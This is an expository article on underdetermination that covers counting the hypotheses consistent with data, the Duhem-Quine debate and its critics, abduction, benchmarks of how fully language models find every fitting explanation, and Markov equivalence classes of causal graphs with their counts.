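# Underdetermination and hypothesis generation: counting the explanations that fit the data and testing whether a reasoner finds them all

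## What it means for data to leave several explanations open

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Physicians, historians and mechanics all encounter it in their work, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how far it limits what science can establish. When a problem is small enough, computer scientists can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence and then check whether a person or a program finds them all.

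The textbook example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* needs only arithmetic. A shopper spent $10 on apples and oranges. Apples cost $1 each and oranges cost $2. The shopper did not buy six oranges, which would have cost $12, but six different baskets do come to exactly $10:

- ten apples and no oranges
- eight apples and one orange
- six apples and two oranges
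- four apples and three oranges
- two apples and four oranges
- no apples and five oranges

Now suppose a friend who carried the bag remembers seven pieces of fruit. With *a* apples and *o* oranges, the bill gives *a* + 2*o* = 10 and the friend's count gives *a* + *o* = 7. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *o* = 3, so the shopper bought four apples and three oranges.

The *hypothesis space* is all the hypotheses that a problem allows anyone to consider before any evidence comes in. Here it is every pair of whole numbers, zero included, with one number for apples and one for oranges. The bill and the friend's count are *observations*. A hypothesis is *consistent* with an observation if both can be true together. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, a method for scoring explanatory reasoning, give a strict version for hypotheses that turn inputs into outputs: for every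 observed input, the hypothesis must return exactly the observed output. The *admissible set* is whatever part of the hypothesis space is consistent with all the observations. In the notation of Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, a test of how fully language models explore such sets, *H* is the hypothesis space, *O* the observations and *H*<sub>O</sub> the admissible set:

*H*<sub>O</sub> = { *h* in *H* : *h* is consistent with every observation in *O* }

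The bill cuts an infinite hypothesis space down to an admissible set of six, and the friend's count cuts the six down to one.

### Why the count depends on the hypothesis space

The count of six depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. "Apples and oranges" might mean at least one of each. The shop might sell half fruits, price everything by weight, or also sell pears at, say, $3. The order in which the cashier rang up the fruit might also matter, in which case each basket splits into many hypotheses. The table shows how each assumption affects the count.

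| What the problem allows | Possibilities that cost $10 | Those that also add up to seven fruits (or seven pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole apples and oranges | 6 | 1 |
| The same, with at least one of each | 4 | 1 |
| Half fruits as well as whole ones | 11 | 1 |
| Any weight of either fruit, at $1 and $2 a pound | infinitely many | 1 |
| Whole apples, oranges and pears | 14 | 2 |
| Whole apples and oranges, in a particular order at the till | 89 | 35 |

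If the purchase could also include pears, the friend's report of seven pieces no longer settles what was bought, because five apples, one orange and one pear also make seven pieces and cost $10. The evidence is the same, but there are more possible explanations to consider. The explanations that fit can therefore be counted only relative to a stated hypothesis space, and two people who give different counts may agree about every observation.

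By definition, adding an observation can shrink the admissible set but never enlarge it. Widening the hypothesis space never removes explanations from the set and may add some, so a claim that only one explanation fits could always be overturned by someone thinking of another that also fits.

The observations need the same care. If the shopper remembers spending "about $10", and "about" means within a dollar, then seventeen baskets of whole apples and oranges fit instead of six. If the shopper spent exactly $10 but the friend had counted eleven pieces, no basket would fit, because the cheapest fruit costs $1. At least one of the friend's count, the prices, or the assumption that the shopper paid for everything would then have to be wrong, but the lack of a fitting basket would not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine found the same difficulty in testing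 scientific theories.

Sometimes nobody has specified which hypotheses are allowed. He et al. give the example of an unknown rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule could be to reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always answer 1. It could also be a lookup table that stores only these three pairs and has no answer for any other input. Testing 12 would separate some of these rules, since reversal gives 21 while division and the constant rule both give 1. Testing zero would separate division from the constant rule, because zero divided by zero is undefined. But if any rule is allowed, infinitely many fit the data. Getting a finite count requires limiting the hypothesis space, for instance by specifying the permitted operations and how many of them one rule may combine.

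### Finite and infinite sets, transient and permanent underdetermination

Curve fitting is the standard example of an admissible set that stays infinite as data are added. If a function *f*(*x*) fits data points at horizontal positions *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, then so does *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ) for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero at every data point. Another data point rules out infinitely many of these curves, but there are still infinitely many others that fit. This too depends on the hypothesis space. If only straight lines are allowed, two points leave exactly one.

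A single measurement can sometimes narrow an infinite set of explanations to one. If the shop sells fruit by weight, infinitely many combinations cost $10, but only one also matches the total weight. Whether evidence could ever separate the candidates matters more to an inquirer than whether there are infinitely many. Philosophers call underdetermination *transient*, a term from Larry Sklar, when it holds only relative to the evidence in hand, and *permanent* when it would remain even with all possible evidence.

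The six baskets are a transient case, and so is much of ordinary science. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression on the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as being bullied, may cause both. The correlation by itself fits all three explanations. An experiment that assigned the games to children at random could distinguish some of them.

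Newton's physics is the classic example of permanent underdetermination. His laws of motion and gravitation give the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. There is a rival explanation for every speed and direction, so the admissible set is infinite, and no observation made inside the universe could rule out any member.

Many real problems fall between these two, because one kind of evidence cannot separate the candidate explanations but another can. Chen and colleagues give the example of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Infinitely many arrangements of electrical sources inside the head would produce identical readings, even if the recording were perfect, but an electrode inside the skull could rule many of them out. Similarly, a finite set of causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by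 arrows from cause to effect, can fit the same passive observations, and experiments can often separate them. In such cases, whether the underdetermination is permanent depends on which observations are allowed.

The explanations in an admissible set don't necessarily deserve equal belief. Consistency with the data is a yes-or-no test, and poor explanations can pass it. Ten apples and no oranges matches the bill, but it would be odd to describe that purchase as "apples and oranges". The lookup table fits its three numbers but explains nothing about them.

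### Two senses of abduction

Abduction is reasoning from observations to hypotheses that would explain them. It includes generating hypotheses and choosing among them, but the people who shaped the idea tended to stress one over the other.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he placed it at the start of inquiry. Inquirers then use deduction to derive testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by the test results. Peirce also gave abduction a logical pattern: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

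The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that this pattern cannot be where new ideas come from. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand. Frankfurt also rejected a weaker reading, on which the pattern is a filter that decides which ideas are worth testing, because if infinitely many hypotheses could account for the same fact, far too many would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Peirce's behalf. Perhaps making a fact "a matter of course" requires explaining it satisfactorily and not just implying it, and then only a handful of candidates might pass. That seems right, but it defends the pattern only as a filter and doesn't explain where A comes from.

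Most philosophers now use "abduction" in Gilbert Harman's sense, inference to the best explanation. In a 1965 paper, he described this as inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If it turns out that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, reconciliation remains possible and so stays in the admissible set, but it may no longer be the best explanation. New evidence can overturn a judgement about which hypothesis in the set is best and later restore it, but it never brings a hypothesis back into the set once it has been ruled out.

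The choice of a best explanation is only as good as the list it is chosen from. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected that the chosen explanation may be merely "the best of a bad lot", because people hardly ever consider all the potential explanations. John Stuart Mill had made a similar complaint in the nineteenth century. He guessed that for any hypothesis that accounts for the known facts, there were probably a thousand others, equally possible, that human minds were not equipped to conceive. Adding "none of the above" guarantees that something on the list is true, but that option makes no definite prediction and is hard to rank as an explanation.

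Counting explanations also requires deciding which hypotheses belong on the same list. Harman (1989), in *Competition for Evidential Support*, held that accepting a best explanation requires knowing which other hypotheses compete with it, and that the principles for deciding this were obscure. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other, as when two possible causes of a fever are both present. The fruit basket example avoids this complication because the shopper bought exactly one basket.

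The split between Peirce and Harman carried over into research on AI. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use "abduction" for two different tasks. In some studies, the model picks the best explanation from a given set, and in others it writes its own. To address this, the survey treats generation and selection as two stages of one process, following the philosopher Peter Lipton.

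### Finding one explanation and finding them all

Finding one explanation that fits and finding all of them are different abilities. Someone who looks at the $10 bill and says "four apples and three oranges" has shown the first. Finding all six baskets also requires a way to move through the possibilities, a record of those already found, and a reason to conclude that none remain. Counting oranges upward from zero provides all three, and the search can stop at six oranges because they cost more than $10. Someone who guesses baskets at random could be right every time and still not notice that two are missing.

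The gap between finding one explanation and finding all of them widens quickly as the problem grows. Suppose a machine shows twenty symptoms, and either of two causes could produce each one. Twenty easy choices, one per symptom, give a complete explanation, but there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such explanations. *On Computing all Abductive Explanations*, by Eiter and Makino, examines the general problem for systems of if-then rules, where an explanation is a smallest set of assumptions from which the observed fact follows. For some queries, a computer can find one explanation quickly, but the number of explanations may grow exponentially with the size of the rule system, in which case just listing them all takes exponential time.

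Tests of reasoning have mostly rewarded finding one explanation that fits the data. Many accept only a single "gold" answer, and He and colleagues object that this counts a consistent alternative as a mistake. An examiner whose key listed only the basket of four apples and three oranges would reject the five other correct answers to the original puzzle. Chen and colleagues instead use separate scores for whether a model's proposals fit the observations and what share of the admissible explanations it finds.

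*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. To write, the model draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Asking the same question again therefore draws another sample from the model's distribution of possible answers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) uses this method with puzzles that have several correct solutions.

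Sampling differs from working through a list because it can return the same answer more than once. If a model gave each of the six baskets with equal probability, six separate requests would produce about four different baskets on average. A model that strongly favoured ten apples would usually produce fewer. The calculation changes if the earlier answers stay in the conversation, because the model then conditions on them, and a request for something new can make repeats less likely.

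## Whether every theory has rivals that fit equally well

The fruit puzzle has a definite count because its terms specify which baskets are possible. But nobody has listed every possible theory of light or gravity, so nobody can count the ones that fit the observations. Some philosophers have still argued that more than one theory always fits. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, describes the strong form of this thesis, that every theory has rivals that all possible evidence would confirm equally well. He thinks it is little more than speculation. The thesis goes far beyond the undisputed point that scientists sometimes lack the data to choose between theories.

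### What a failed prediction leaves open

The dispute goes back to Duhem's *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Duhem noticed that a hypothesis in physics predicts nothing observable by itself. To get a prediction, a physicist has to combine it with other hypotheses, assumptions about the surroundings, and a theory of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one part of this combination is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

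Suppose a hypothesis and three auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation, and the observation does not occur. Each of the four statements could be true or false, which gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all four are true. The hypothesis is true in seven of the remaining 15.

Astronomers faced this choice twice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, they kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, so astronomers tried the same remedy and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. They never found it. Einstein's general theory of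 relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

Duhem trusted the "good sense" of physicists to tell them when to give up a hypothesis. These two cases give little reason to share his confidence, since proposing a missing planet was sensible both times but worked only once. When the predictions first failed, astronomers couldn't tell which assumption was wrong, but they could look for each planet, and the results eventually helped them find the error.

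Duhem also denied that a single "crucial experiment" could refute one theory and thereby establish its rival. In the nineteenth century, the particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory, but the result required interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, his apparatus showed only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Duhem argued that the result counted against the particle system of optics as a whole, and that physicists could have built another particle theory that agreed with it if they had tried.

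He also objected that even if the experiment had refuted the particle hypothesis outright, it would not have proved that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody had yet imagined. Twentieth-century physicists did adopt a third view, in which light has both wave and particle aspects.

### Quine's extension and Laudan's objection

Duhem made his claims about physics. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended them to all beliefs. He pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, while logic and mathematics lie far inside. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses could give up the belief about the houses, but she could also decide that she is on the wrong street or hallucinating.

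Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. Some people had already proposed giving up the law of the excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine did not think all such revisions equally sensible. People prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible and to keep them simple, so they would give up a belief about the houses on Elm Street long before they gave up a law of logic.

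Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objected that this argument confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. He granted that people can cling to any theory, but this is a fact about psychology. If Quine meant that doing so is always rational, he needed an argument, and Laudan could not find one. Redefining "Elm Street" to refer to Oak Street, which does have brick houses, keeps the sentence but abandons the original belief. A person can also always claim to have hallucinated the contrary evidence, but Quine had given no reason to think this is always rational.

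Changing the auxiliary assumptions is a more serious option, and Laudan distinguished two ways to do it. One is to delete whichever assumptions led to the false prediction. This always restores consistency, but it also gives up everything else those assumptions helped to explain, along with the evidence they contributed. The other is to replace them with new assumptions that imply what was observed. Nobody has proved that a suitable replacement always exists, and one that looks suitable can still fail when tested, as Vulcan did.

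Laudan also distinguished a weaker claim from a much stronger one. The *nonuniqueness thesis* holds that for any theory and any evidence supporting it, at least one rival has equal support. The *egalitarian thesis* holds that evidence never favours any theory over its rivals, so a flat Earth would be as credible as a round one. Laudan argued that "come what may" depends on the egalitarian thesis, and that Quine, in his later book *Word and Object* (1960), at most asserts the nonuniqueness thesis without arguing for it.

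Quine's defenders answer that the standards of good reasoning Laudan uses to rule out foolish revisions are, on Quine's picture, also beliefs that people could revise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each revised set of beliefs would probably look best by its own standards. This reply is fair to Quine, but doubt about the standards of reasoning applies to beliefs about brick houses as much as to beliefs about atoms. It doesn't give a scientist who accepts ordinary standards any particular rival theory to worry about.

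Some sociologists of science reasoned that if evidence cannot settle which theory scientists accept, then social or political interests must. Norton calls this the "gap argument" and notes that its second step needs evidence of its own. Even if the evidence leaves the choice of theory open, someone still has to show what settled it in each case.

### When the same evidence supports several theories

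The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails *holist* underdetermination, because it arises from testing beliefs as a group. It distinguishes this from *contrastive* underdetermination, in which one body of evidence supports several theories. The contrastive problem can arise even when no prediction has failed. A physicist who knew which assumption to blame would still not know whether an unfamiliar theory fitted the data equally well. Quine's view links the two problems, because each way of revising our beliefs produces a different total theory. Anyone who doesn't share this view needs a separate argument for each problem.

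Curve fitting seems to provide an example of the contrastive problem, since infinitely many curves fit the same data points. But any two curves in the family described earlier differ everywhere except at the data points, so one exact measurement anywhere else would rule out at least one of them. The example therefore doesn't show that some theories have rivals that no evidence could rule out. Scientific theorising also rarely consists of drawing curves through points.

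The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a stronger example in *The Scientific Image* (1980), using Newtonian universes that differ only in their absolute velocity. No observation can tell them apart. Adding the same constant velocity *v* to every body in the universe shifts each one by an extra *vt* after a time *t*, so the distances between bodies don't change. Newton's gravitational force depends on those distances, so the forces don't change either. Adding a constant velocity also doesn't change any acceleration, so the laws of motion still hold. Everything that an observer inside the universe could measure is therefore the same for every value of *v*.

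The versions certainly fit the evidence equally well, but it is less clear that they are interesting rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that each version adds to Newton's theory a claim about absolute velocity that, according to the theory itself, no evidence could support. A sensible Newtonian can decline to make any such claim, which leaves only one theory. Someone who believed in the wrong velocity would still be right about nearly everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that there is no general guarantee that anyone can remove the untestable part of a theory and keep the rest, and that treating the different versions as literally the same theory requires strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. For Newton's mechanics, however, physicists have managed without absolute rest, so van Fraassen's example gives little support to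 the idea that whole theories have serious rivals.

André Kukla proposed several general recipes for constructing a rival to any theory. Such a recipe would be a stronger argument for underdetermination than any single example. One turns a theory T into T′, the claim that everything T implies about observations is true but T itself is false. Another produces the claim that T is true while someone is observing and different laws apply the rest of the time. If these constructions count as rivals, every theory has a rival that fits the observations equally well.

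Stanford replies that such rivals amount to the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. They threaten the belief in rocks and trees as much as any scientific theory, so they reveal no special problem for science. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that a rival of this kind is parasitic on the original theory, because its predictions can be worked out only by using T. The chapter *Underdetermination in Science* counts this against Kukla's rivals but warns against making it a strict test. Scientists can have good reason to use a theory for its predictions while knowing that its explanation is wrong, and accepting T′ is much like treating T this way.

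### Whether equivalence lasts

Laudan and Leplin made a broader attack in their 1991 paper "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination". Philosophers usually call two theories *empirically equivalent* when they have the same observational consequences. Laudan and Leplin argued from three facts that few people dispute:

- New instruments and methods change what scientists can observe.
- Deriving an observable prediction from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions.
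- Scientists add and drop auxiliary assumptions as they learn more.

Two theories with the same observational consequences today may therefore have different ones later, so a judgement that they are equivalent holds only for a particular state of science. According to Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, for example, the particle and wave theories of light both accounted for all of geometric optics, which treats light as rays. Physicists could tell the two theories apart once they turned to the causes of refraction and Foucault compared the speed of light in water and air.

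One reply is to treat the auxiliary assumptions as part of each theory, and if necessary to compare complete systems of belief about the world. Changing the auxiliaries then can't break the equivalence, because a system with different auxiliaries is a different system. But as Samir Okasha objected, people cared about underdetermination because it seemed to affect the theories that scientists actually accept, and a result about complete systems might not affect any of them.

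Another reply is that a theory is underdetermined as long as it always has some equivalent rival, even if particular equivalences don't last. This is logically correct, but it requires a reason to expect a new rival each time the old one fails. The Newtonian example provides such a reason only for theories that contain a quantity like absolute velocity, which can vary without affecting any observation.

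Laudan and Leplin then argued that even permanent equivalence would matter less than people think, because theories with identical observational consequences can have different support. For example, the hypothesis that regular reading of scripture causes puberty in boys correctly implies that boys who read scripture regularly will reach puberty. Every sensible alternative implies this too, so the observation doesn't support the hypothesis. Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't imply it. Seeing a black crow gives some reason to expect the next crow to be black, although neither bird's colour follows from the other's. A theory may also follow from a more general one that has succeeded elsewhere, and so gain support that its rival lacks.

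Probability theory shows how far this goes. Let T₁ and T₂ be two theories and E the evidence, and write P(T₁|E) for the probability of T₁ once E is known. Then

P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)]

The first bracket compares the theories before the evidence comes in, and the second compares how probable each made that evidence. Laudan and Leplin's point about general theories works because two theories can imply the same observations and still give different probabilities to evidence that neither implies. But if T₁ and T₂ give the same probability to every possible observation, the second bracket is always 1, and no evidence can change the balance between them. Laudan and Leplin therefore showed that theories with the same observable consequences need not be permanently tied in support, but they did not rule out such ties.

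John Earman made a similar point in "Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason" (1993), arguing that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without specifying a method of inductive reasoning, which Laudan and Leplin had not done. He chose the Bayesian method, which updates probabilities in the way just described. He then identified specific reasons to doubt its long-run reliability when hypotheses use a richer vocabulary than the evidence does, as hypotheses about unobservable things do. These reasons don't reduce to a general doubt about all induction.

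Earman also gave two examples from physics. One replaces the gravitational field in Newton's theory with curved spacetime. The other concerns universes, permitted by general relativity, that differ in overall shape in ways no observer inside them could detect. He suggested that a few such cases are enough to make one worry that there are many more, which we have missed only for lack of imagination, though he conceded that he hadn't shown how far the problem extends.

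Most philosophers of science have not shared this worry. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and it is unclear what they imply about theories such as the germ theory of disease. Philip Kitcher replied that critics should produce a rival explanation, and then scientists can decide whether to take it seriously. This is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but as an argument it assumes that a rival nobody has thought of gives no reason for doubt. Stanford disputes this assumption, citing the historical record of unconceived alternatives.

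### Norton's two arguments

Norton gives two arguments against the universal thesis. The first is that the thesis relies on a poor account of induction, in which evidence confirms every theory that implies it, and confirms them all equally. This can't be right, because if a theory T implies the evidence, so does "T, and the Moon is hollow", and the evidence would confirm both equally.

Serious accounts of induction add further conditions, and Norton argues that these often favour one theory over rivals that fit the data equally well. Suppose someone proposes that the world came into existence in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. This implies the same observations as ordinary geology, but the fossils give no more reason to choose 4004 BC than 8008 BC or last Tuesday. In a randomised medical trial, the only systematic difference between the groups is the treatment. If the treated patients do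 better, that supports the claim that the treatment works more than it supports any other hypothesis that would have implied the same result.

Norton's argument also affects Duhem's problem about blame, because probabilities can spread the effect of a failed prediction unevenly across a group of beliefs. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that when a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply an observation, a failed prediction can make each of them more likely, even though it proves that they are not both true. In a made-up example with 100 equally likely cases, both are true in 10, only H in 20, only A in 20, and neither in 50. The prediction fails in all 40 cases where exactly one of them is true, and in 10 of the 50 where neither is. H has a probability of 30% before the test. If the prediction fails, 50 cases remain and H is true in 20 of them, so its probability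 rises to 40%. The probability of A rises by the same amount.

Norton says that most accounts of induction leave open whether evidence will pick out one theory. A follower of Quine can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that any account of induction is itself a belief that people might revise. This answer has the same drawback as the earlier reply to Laudan, because it turns a problem about scientific theories into a problem about all reasoning.

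Carrier, by contrast, defends the underdetermination thesis, but only for a method that tests a hypothesis by deducing its consequences and checking them. To choose between the hypotheses that pass, scientists have to rely on something else, such as simplicity. Carrier and Norton seem to agree about more than their conclusions suggest, since both think that observational consequences alone cannot rule out every rival and that scientists use other considerations too. Norton treats these considerations as part of how evidence works, while Carrier treats them as values that scientists bring to the evidence.

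Norton's second argument concerns the examples. He claims that if a short proof can show that two theories have the same observational consequences, they may well be one theory in two notations. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Proving the equivalence requires a manageable description of what each theory implies about observations.
2. Normally the only way to give such a description is to use the theory's own central concepts.
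3. A short proof must therefore connect the central concepts of one theory with those of the other, which is likely to be possible only if their structures are similar.
4. If each structure converts into the other without loss, the theories probably describe the same facts. Norton's example is the two early versions of quantum mechanics, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics.
5. If one theory has something extra, the other theory's success shows that the extra part is not needed to account for the observations, so it may correspond to nothing real.

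Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electricity and motion is an example of the last case. It made the same observable predictions as Einstein's special relativity but included an ether with a true state of rest. Physicists came to regard that state of rest as a fiction, but Lorentz never did, and Norton concedes that nothing forced him to.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, explain why it can be risky to dismiss the extra part of a theory and treat it as identical to its rival. Suppose one theory is standard particle physics and the other adds a dragon in someone's garage that nobody can currently detect. If scientists invented a dragon detector a century from now, there would have been two theories all along. Similarly, physicists have dismissed absolute velocity as surplus, but they would have to bring it back if they came to accept David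 Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which requires it.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus also describe a case in which treating two rivals as one theory was clearly useful. A magnet and a conductor that move relative to each other produce the same electric current whichever of them is "really" moving, but physicists in 1905 explained the two cases differently. Einstein concluded that there was only one situation, described in two ways. Galileo, by contrast, had thought that people below deck on a ship were either moving or not, even if they couldn't tell which. Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that treating rivals as identical is right when there is good reason to believe in fewer things, and that there is no rule for deciding when that is.

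Norton himself states another limit of his argument, which is that it applies only to theories that can be proved equivalent in a short space. Two theories with completely different structures might make the same predictions about every possible observation even if no one could show it. So the argument weakens the known examples as evidence for the universal thesis, but it does not show the thesis is false.

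### Cases that can be demonstrated

No one has proved or disproved that every theory has a rival that fits the data equally well. In individual cases, though, it can be proved mathematically that two theories fit equally well.

Earman's example of differently shaped universes comes from work by Clark Glymour and David Malament in 1977. An observer can receive light only from a limited region, and in some universes that general relativity allows, even an observer who lived forever would see only a small part of the whole. Two universes can match throughout that part and differ elsewhere. Similarly, an insect that could see only a metre in any direction could not tell whether it lived on an endless flat sheet or on one rolled into a very wide cylinder. John Manchak later showed that the problem remains even if the observer may assume that the local laws of physics hold everywhere. Norton considers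 the example contrived and notes that cosmologists normally make further assumptions that settle what lies beyond view. Those assumptions exclude some universes from consideration, but the observations themselves still fit more than one universe.

The oldest case, and the easiest to check, comes from ancient astronomy. Astronomers believed that heavenly bodies move in circles at a constant speed, yet the Sun appears to move faster in winter, making winter about six days shorter than summer. Around 200 BC, as Carrier relates, Apollonius of Perge showed that two arrangements account for this equally well. In one, the Sun moves around a single circle whose centre lies some distance from the Earth. In the other, the Sun moves around a small circle whose centre moves around a larger circle centred on the Earth.

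Drawing each arrangement as two arrows, joined end to end, shows why they agree. In the first, a short fixed arrow runs from the Earth to the centre of the circle, and a long turning arrow runs from there to the Sun. In the second, the long turning arrow runs from the Earth to the centre of the small circle, and a short arrow runs from there to the Sun. If the small circle turns so that the short arrow always points in the same direction, both arrangements use the same two arrows in a different order. The order does not affect where the arrows end, so the Sun is in the same place at every moment.

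As methods for calculating the Sun's position, these are the same theory, as Norton would expect from so short a proof, but as claims about the heavens they differ, because one gives the Sun a single sphere and the other gives it two. The number of arrangements that fit also depends on which ones the astronomer allows. There are exactly two if the choice is between an off-centre circle and a small circle carried by a centred one. If combinations are allowed, there are infinitely many. The astronomer could place the centre only part of the way out and make up the rest with a smaller circle, and any division of the short arrow into two parts would work.

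## How many causal graphs fit the same data

Statisticians and computer scientists have defined the possible hypotheses about causal structure precisely enough to count the ones that fit the data. The hypotheses are all the causal graphs on a given list of variables. An arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y by some route that doesn't pass through the other variables on the list, and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The standard counts also assume that no unlisted variable influences two of the listed ones, and that there is enough data to establish every statistical relationship exactly.

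Two variables allow three graphs: X → Y, Y → X, and no arrow. A correlation between X and Y rules out the third but fits the other two equally well. With three or more variables, passive observation can sometimes reveal which way an arrow points.

### Markov equivalence

Two variables are *independent* if learning the value of one gives no information about the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. Suppose rain (X) wets a pavement (Y), and the wet pavement makes people slip (Z). Rain and slipping are correlated. But if rain affects slipping only through the pavement, then once we know whether the pavement is wet, learning whether it rained does not change the probability that someone slips, so P(z|x,y) = P(z|y).

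A causal graph implies that the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, giving its probability once its direct causes are known. For the chain X → Y → Z, the product is P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y). Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, used this to show that some graphs can't be told apart. By the definition of conditional probability, P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), so

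P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y) = P(y) P(x|y) P(z|y)

The right-hand side is the product for the fork X ← Y → Z, in which Y causes both X and Z. Applying the same step to Y and Z gives the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z. These three graphs can produce exactly the same set of probability distributions.

The fourth way to connect X and Z through Y is the *collider*, X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z are independent until Y is known and then become dependent. Suppose a bell rings if at least one of two coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell has rung and the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads. This is the reverse of the chains and the fork, where X and Z are dependent until Y is known.

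Graphs that imply the same independencies form a *Markov equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and the same *unshielded colliders*, which are colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow.

Both parts of the test can be checked from the independencies in the data. If an arrow joins two variables, they remain dependent whatever else is known. If no arrow joins them, they become independent once the direct causes of both are known. If X and Z are each joined to Y but not to each other, Y is a collider exactly when no set of known variables that includes Y makes X and Z independent.

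Colliders can also determine the direction of other arrows. If X → Y ← Z is an unshielded collider and a fourth variable W is joined only to Y, the arrow between Y and W must point to W, because the opposite direction would create new colliders. Researchers summarise a class in one diagram, the *essential graph*. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines it as having an arrow wherever the direction is the same in every graph in the class and a plain line wherever it differs.

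Inferring a class from data also requires assuming *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence. Suppose the bell rings exactly when two fair coins match. Then neither coin alone gives information about the bell, although the two together determine it. The data would look the same if the bell and one coin determined the other coin. Verma and Pearl accept the assumption, citing a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that such coincidences have probability zero under reasonable conditions. This result is more reassuring for probabilities that arise more or less haphazardly in nature than for devices that someone designed.

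### The 25 graphs on three variables

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs, and the test sorts them into 11 classes.

| Number of arrows | Graphs | Classes | Sizes of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | one class of 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | three classes of 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | three classes of 3 and three of 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | one class of 6 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | |

In a graph of three variables, a single arrow can join any of the three pairs and point either way, and observational data can't show which way it points. With two arrows, one variable is in the middle, and each choice of middle variable allows four graphs. The two chains and the fork form a class of three, and the collider is in a class by itself.

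When an arrow joins each pair of three variables, the arrows can point in eight ways. Two of these form a cycle, which leaves six. Each of the six corresponds to one ordering of the variables, with every arrow running from earlier to later. These graphs imply no independencies, so they belong to the same equivalence class. An investigator who finds that every pair of variables remains dependent, whether or not the third is known, has learned nothing about the direction of any arrow.

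### Larger graphs

*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2001) uses a computer program to count the classes for up to ten variables. The ten-variable case took nearly 2,253 hours on a machine from the mid-1990s.

| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Graphs per class | Classes with one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.27 | 36% |
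| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.94 | 32% |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.33 | 30% |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 1,067,825 | 3.54 | 29% |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 28% |

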